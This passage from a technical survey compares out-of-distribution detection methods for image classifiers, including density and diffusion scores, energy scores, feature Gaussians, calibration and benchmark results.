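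Researchers are still trying to make detection by density work. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on the entropy explanation and shows theoretically that raising the entropy of unfamiliar data can improve detection by likelihood. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) train a diffusion model on the features of a pretrained classifier to test whether detection fails because density is measured on pixels. Using features instead of pixels changes the coordinates in which they measure density, and the theory section showed that this choice can decide whether detection works.

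### Scores from a diffusion model's denoising

The best scores in the table don't use a density. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The model was trained only on familiar images, so it should restore those best.

That reasoning has a gap. *EigenScore* argues that a denoiser's average error must be larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But the inequality behind this claim compares two denoisers on the same images, not one denoiser on two sets of images. *DUO*, which shares an author with *EigenScore*, makes the right comparison. For an ideal denoiser of the familiar data,

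error on unfamiliar images − error on familiar images = difference in difficulty + mismatch.

Difficulty is the error that remains even with a denoiser made for the images being tested. Mismatch is the extra error from using a denoiser made for other images, and it is never negative. Suppose the difficulty is 10 for familiar images and 4 for simpler, unfamiliar ones, and the mismatch adds 3. The unfamiliar images then have a total error of 7, so they seem more familiar than the images with an error of 10. Simple images can therefore get a misleadingly low reconstruction error for much the same reason that they get a misleadingly high density.

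Javid and colleagues also measure how strongly the network's internal features respond when they nudge the noisy image in 32 random directions. Suppose all familiar images lie on two parallel sheets and an unfamiliar one lies halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the denoiser outputs an image near the middle and restores the unfamiliar one very well. But a small nudge there can shift the output towards either sheet, so the response is large. DUO combines this sensitivity with the reconstruction error and sets their weights using only familiar data.

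EigenScore also measures sensitivity, but at the network's output. It took 9.48 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.28 seconds for DUO. DUO still performed poorly in some tests, with an AUROC of 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.544 on CelebA when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data.

Small differences between these methods mean little, because the same method gets very different scores in different papers. Shoushtari and colleagues reported an average of 0.869 for EigenScore, while *DUO* lists 0.838. Tuning may account for much of the difference, since Shoushtari and colleagues got 0.834 when they used one fixed group of settings. For LMD, a detector that erases parts of an image and has a diffusion model fill them in, *EigenScore* and *DUO* both list 0.821 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*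 (2026) lists 0.992. The agreement between *EigenScore* and *DUO* is not independent confirmation, since *DUO* repeats *EigenScore*'s figures for most of the older methods.

Each diffusion model in this comparison is separate from the classifier whose errors the score is supposed to reveal. Their success shows that generative training can produce a useful warning signal, but not that a hybrid model's own density provides one.

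### Calibration on familiar and shifted data

When a network's confidence is accurate, users need a separate warning less often. Grathwohl and colleagues found that JEM was almost perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-100, while the same architecture trained only to classify was two percentage points more accurate but highly overconfident. On CIFAR-10, both networks were more accurate and well calibrated.

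They also trained both models on only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. The plain classifier was 78.0% accurate and JEM was 74.9% accurate. Giving JEM the remaining images without labels noticeably improved its calibration but, to their surprise, not its accuracy.

Not all hybrids are well calibrated. Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 models, for example, were overconfident. Temperature scaling can also reduce overconfidence, with much less computation than training a hybrid. It divides every logit by one constant T, chosen to give the best label probabilities on held-out labelled data. With three classes and logits of (4, 0, 0), the classifier is 96% confident in the first class. Dividing by T = 2 reduces this to 79%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the plain classifier would keep its accuracy.

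Grathwohl and colleagues point out that JEM needs no extra data for calibration, unlike Platt scaling methods such as temperature scaling. But they did not test whether JEM is better calibrated than a classifier with a well-chosen temperature. Without that comparison, JEM's lower accuracy and longer training are hard to justify by calibration alone.

They also measured calibration only on familiar data, so their results don't show whether it holds when the data shift. A classifier calibrated by temperature scaling will probably become miscalibrated, because it uses the same T for every input. If an unfamiliar image produces logits of (12, 0, 0), the classifier is still 99.5% confident after dividing by 2. In Guérin and colleagues' brightness experiment, a classifier calibrated on the original images would have stayed calibrated only if its average confidence had fallen about as far as its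 accuracy, and choosing T on those images doesn't ensure that. Training on generated images may help JEM, but it doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar inputs, since JEM is still highly confident on uniform noise.

A method that detects unfamiliar data well can also be poorly calibrated on familiar data. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that two methods based on density estimation, Posterior Networks and Mahalanobis distance, were the best at separating CIFAR-100 images from uniform noise but were very poorly calibrated on CIFAR-100.

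A hybrid could try to stay calibrated under shift by lowering its confidence as the density falls. The invertible hybrid's rejection rule is an abrupt version of this. How well the correction works depends on how reliably the density ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's photographs, so the correction would make the classifier more cautious about the photographs it was trained to recognise.

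## Comparisons with ordinary classifiers and separate detectors

Engineers can detect unfamiliar inputs without training a hybrid. They can compute a score from an ordinary classifier's logits, fit a simple density to its features, or check inputs with a separate density model before classifying them. If these methods work as well as a hybrid's own density, detection alone is a poor reason to train one network to both classify and generate.

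### The energy score of an ordinary classifier

Like JEM, an ordinary classifier has a log-sum-exp, LSE(x) = log Σ exp(f(x)[y]). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used it as an "energy score" without retraining the network. They flag an input if

LSE(x) ≤ τ,

where the threshold τ lets most familiar inputs pass. The usual baseline is the highest label probability, whose logarithm is

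log max p(y|x) = largest logit − LSE(x).

The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, which may be informative. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 100% confident about a CIFAR-10 photograph and 99% confident about a house number, but its LSE values were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

With thresholds that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the confidence test also accepted 51% of unfamiliar images and the energy test accepted 33%, averaged over six data sets. Their average AUROCs differed little, at 0.909 for confidence and 0.919 for energy.

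Liu and colleagues call energy scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs", which is too strong. Ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, so it can't guarantee this. The score probably works for a more modest reason. A small gradient step on one training image's logits changes its LSE in proportion to

p(correct label) − Σ p(y|x)².

An ordinary classifier's outputs can be turned into a score for how familiar an image is by taking the log of the sum of their exponentials. If a small training step adjusts the outputs for an image directly, the score changes in proportion to the correct label's probability minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the labels. For label probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, with the first label correct, this difference is 0.8 − 0.66 = 0.14. It is never negative when the correct label is the most probable one, so training tends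 to raise the scores of familiar images, but it has no term that lowers the scores of unfamiliar ones.

Even so, the plain classifier's energy score had an AUROC of 0.91 on SVHN, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on CelebA. It did better than JEM's density on all three and about as well as JEM's label probability. Fine-tuning the plain classifier to give low scores to a large collection of web images raised its AUROCs to 0.99, 0.94 and 1.00, but JEM was not trained with any such examples of unfamiliar images.

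### A Gaussian density on the features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, fit a density after training the classifier. They pass the training set through the network once and record each image's feature vector z. The mean and covariance of each class's vectors define a Gaussian q(z|y), and the density of a new image's features is

q(z) = Σ q(z|y) q(y),

where q(y) is the share of class y. A low density marks an image as unfamiliar. If the density is high, the entropy of the label probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread, indicates whether the image is ambiguous. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, includes the same method.

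The table shows AUROC for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one classifier | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Energy score, one classifier | 0.946 | 0.889 | 0.881 |
| Feature density, one classifier | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Entropy, average of five classifiers | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

The feature density performed about as well as five classifiers but needed one pass through one network. Accuracy stayed at 96.0%. On a harder test with ImageNet classifiers, the feature density scored only 0.594, compared with 0.539 for the energy score and 0.507 for entropy.

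### A separate density model

The most complete way to separate classification from generative modeling is to train a second network to model q(x). The classifier then answers only if log q(x) ≥ τ, as in the rejection rule from the theory section. Generative training can't affect the classifier, and an engineer can replace either network without retraining the other. However, the engineer has to train and run a second network, and its density has the weaknesses described in the theory and experiments on typicality. Any other score, including the diffusion-based ones, can replace log q(x).

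A separate generator is not always a better detector than the classifier's own features. Mukhoti and colleagues' feature density detected SVHN slightly less well than DUO, the best diffusion-based detector in the earlier comparison, but it detected CIFAR-100 better. However, their features had the advantage of being trained with labels, and the figures come from different papers.

### Why fit the classifier and the density separately?

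Mukhoti and colleagues could have discarded the softmax layer and used their Gaussians for both classification and density estimation, since the Gaussians also define a classifier by Bayes' rule. They argue against this because the best classifier maximizes log p(y|z), while the best feature density maximizes log q(z). A mixture with one Gaussian per class has a single set of means and covariances, which may not be able to maximize both.

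They illustrate this with synthetic data that has three classes and 4% label noise. Fitting the mixture to the labels given the features, to the features alone and to both together produced three different solutions. The joint fit also assigned no uncertainty to a point that the label noise made ambiguous.

This is an example of the misspecification described in the theory section. The features of real classes rarely follow a Gaussian exactly, so it makes sense to keep a separate softmax layer, which adds almost no computation. It doesn't follow that a more flexible hybrid has to compromise. Mukhoti and colleagues' classifier and density model also share every layer up to the features, although only the classification loss trains those layers.

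### What a classifier's features can miss

Supporters of hybrids can reply that features trained only to separate classes may discard what makes an input unusual. A classifier can separate cats from trucks without representing how cats differ from dogs. If it maps dogs to the same features as cats, which is called feature collapse, dogs will have a high feature density however well the Gaussians fit.

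A classifier can discard differences that it doesn't need to separate its training classes, which makes some unfamiliar inputs hard to detect from its features. Li, Lu and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. The network was 95% accurate, but a score based on feature distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A model of the pixels at least has access to the difference between cats and dogs, and a hybrid's generative objective encourages the network to keep that difference.

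To estimate how much information classifiers lose, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the features of familiar inputs from those of unfamiliar ones, using examples of both, an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a set of categories absent from ImageNet. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

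Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent collapse by limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch distances:

K₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K₂ · ‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit stops different images from having the same features. To encourage this, the methods combine residual blocks, x + g(x), like those in the residual flows, with spectral normalization, which restricts how much each layer can stretch its input. If g shrinks every distance to at most c times the original, with c below 1, the block's output distances are between 1 − c and 1 + c times the originals.

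This limit can become very weak in a deep network. With c = 0.5, ten blocks are guaranteed to preserve only about a thousandth of the original distance between two images. The limit also applies to distances measured in pixel values, and by that measure a dog on grass may be closer to a cat on grass than two cats are to each other. Still, the feature densities of clothing images and digits overlapped in two older architectures but not in a regularized ResNet.

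A hybrid might keep information that a classifier discards, but that doesn't guarantee that its density will separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then deliberately made the covariances less accurate. Detection of unfamiliar inputs improved steadily as the density model got worse.

### New categories in large benchmarks

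*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods under common rules. Its "near" test sets contain new categories that are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and its "far" sets contain easier cases. For ImageNet, it grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so the lower scores on the near sets partly result from the grouping.

The table shows AUROC for five scores computed from an ordinary classifier. Mahalanobis distance measures how far features are from the nearest class mean, allowing for their covariance. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all classes together. ASH removes many of the weaker feature activations and rescales the rest before scoring.

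| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH was the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On the near sets, the energy score was no better than the highest label probability. Relative Mahalanobis distance did much better than plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet, which supports the theoretical argument for comparing two densities instead of using one.

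Zhang and colleagues left out detectors based on generative models, which they said had not yet been shown to scale to ImageNet and were generally less competitive. Their benchmark therefore provides scores to compare a hybrid against, but doesn't show whether a hybrid can do better. It also offers some support for the argument about discarded information. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features, learned without labels, detected new categories better than a supervised network of the same design in every comparison. Richer features can therefore help even when they don't come from a generative model.

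### Changes in appearance

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the benchmark in which blurred photographs, artworks and newly collected photographs of ImageNet's categories counted as familiar. Most detectors' AUROC fell by more than 0.10 on the near sets. For the detector that uses the highest label probability, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on the near sets and from 0.852 to 0.723 on the far sets.

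In this test, an alarm on any of these images counts as a mistake by the detector. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when the images were added, so a detector could score worse for warning about the classifier's real errors.

The same kinds of score have the opposite problem when the aim is to detect the change itself, because they often miss it. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that detectors built on existing classifiers performed close to chance when the appearance of ImageNet images changed slightly. For larger changes, most had an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.76.

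Results on computer code also depended on the kind of change. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), Mahalanobis distance detected changes in a program's tokens with an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.571 for the highest label probability. For another kind of change, every detector used with the classification tasks scored below 0.59.

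Better detection also doesn't imply fewer errors. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several methods which alter a network's activations to improve its detection score left average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images unchanged.

### Do these benchmarks measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the label and distance in feature space are both the wrong quantities for detecting inputs from another distribution. Some ImageNet photographs contain several labelled objects, so a classifier can reasonably be uncertain about them even though they are familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures were unfamiliar, but the classifiers were as confident about them as about ordinary ImageNet images.

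Their criticism is strongest for new categories. In one language test, a classifier trained on one collection of sentence pairs failed to flag more than 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the classifier may not have needed to flag them. Whether these failures mattered depends on the classifier's accuracy on SNLI.

Training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can increase its errors. Li, Lu and colleagues found that such training improved detection of most new categories but reduced accuracy by more than ten points on familiar categories whose appearance had changed. A benchmark that measures only detection would not show this loss.

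Other critics want detectors to find wrong predictions. *OODBench* (2026) reports that recent research has moved from detecting new categories to detecting misclassified samples. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar data were generally worse at detecting misclassifications than specialized methods. These findings strengthen the case for testing how well a hybrid's density identifies the classifier's errors.

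A detector can also learn to recognize a benchmark's data sets rather than unfamiliarity in general. Some methods use examples from an unfamiliar data set to choose how much weight each network layer gets, then test on other images from that data set. When *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) held out entire data sets, most of the reported gain disappeared. Benchmarks can also be wrong about which images are unfamiliar. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a supposedly unfamiliar photograph that duplicated one in ImageNet.

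Detector rankings also change with the classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2%, then declined slightly as modern training methods raised accuracy further. No detector was best on every classifier. A hybrid's advantage over one detector on one classifier may therefore be due to the choice of baseline.

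### How much could the model change before its prediction does?

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, assess a prediction by calculating how wrong the model could be without the predicted label changing, rather than estimating how wrong it might be. Their method needs a generative classifier because it uses the joint probability of the label and the input.

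Their global measure replaces a share ε of the model's joint distribution with any other distribution. Let Δ be the joint probability of the input with its predicted label, minus its joint probability with the runner-up label. In the worst case, all the replacement probability goes to the input with the runner-up label. The two labels tie when (1 − ε)Δ = ε, so the measure is

r = Δ / (1 + Δ).

Suppose there are only two labels, and the joint probabilities of an input with each label are 0.03 and 0.01. The predicted label then has a probability of 75%, and replacing about 2% of the distribution can change the prediction. If the joint probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.0001, the label probability is still 75%, but replacing about 0.02% is enough. Δ equals the probability of the input times the gap between the top two label probabilities, so it combines typicality with confidence.

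A local measure changes the model's individual parameters instead of the whole distribution. Detavernier and De Bock compared both measures with six measures of uncertainty on 14 small tabular data sets. They rejected the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. In the harder setting, they trained on only 50 examples and replaced 20% of the feature values with wrong ones. Averaging their naive Bayes results over the data sets gives:

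| Measure | Standard setting | Little data and corrupted features |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability | 0.893 | 0.829 |
| Entropy, average of ten models | 0.896 | 0.834 |
| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.842 |

Local robustness was the best measure on six data sets in the standard setting and nine in the harder one. But on average it scored below the uncertainty measures in the standard setting and only slightly above them in the harder one.

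The global measure did poorly alone. In the standard setting, however, merging its ranking with an uncertainty ranking beat both separate rankings on eight of the 14 data sets, although never by more than 0.015. This modestly supports using typicality alongside confidence. The experiments included no images or discriminative classifiers, so they can't show whether a hybrid network would benefit in the same way.

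### Comparing alarms with actual errors

One direct way to test a detector is to count the wrong answers it stops and the right answers it discards. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) provides enough data to estimate both. Wang added a small generative classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18's logits and rejected images whose density under the predicted class was below that class's threshold. Wang set each threshold to reject 1% of the class's correctly classified training images.

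The last two columns below are estimates based on Wang's accuracies and rejection rates for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Accuracy before rejection | Rejected | Accuracy on the rest | Rejected images with right answers | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.0% | 4.1% | 95.6% | 80% | 16% |
| Mildly corrupted | 87.7% | 23.5% | 96.6% | 59% | 79% |
| Severely corrupted | 56.0% | 59.1% | 77.7% | 41% | 79% |

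On corrupted images, the rule caught about four in five errors, but it also rejected many correct answers, especially when the corruption was mild. It caught few errors on unaltered images. Wang did not test whether rejecting the same share of images by label probability would work as well, so the density may have added little to the classifier's ordinary confidence.

Brain recordings provide stronger evidence for generative detectors. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* found that performance dropped substantially on shifted recordings and that only generative methods protected against failure by flagging those recordings. Discriminative methods prevented errors by flagging uncertain inputs, including familiar ones. The two kinds of warning may therefore complement each other in medical use, but the generative warnings could come from a separate model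 instead of the classifier's own network.

A detector's average score may be misleading, for example on medical images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks and found that whether an artefact was detected could depend on its colour. Feature-based methods lost more performance than confidence-based methods as the colour varied. A hospital would need to test a detector on the artefacts its own equipment produces and check whether those artefacts cause wrong predictions.

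Users may also want to know how far accuracy has fallen across a batch of new data, even if they can't identify individual errors. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for estimating this without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted data sets. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial corruptions, but not for the full range of real ones. Users therefore still need to check a sample of predictions by hand, including some that were not flagged.
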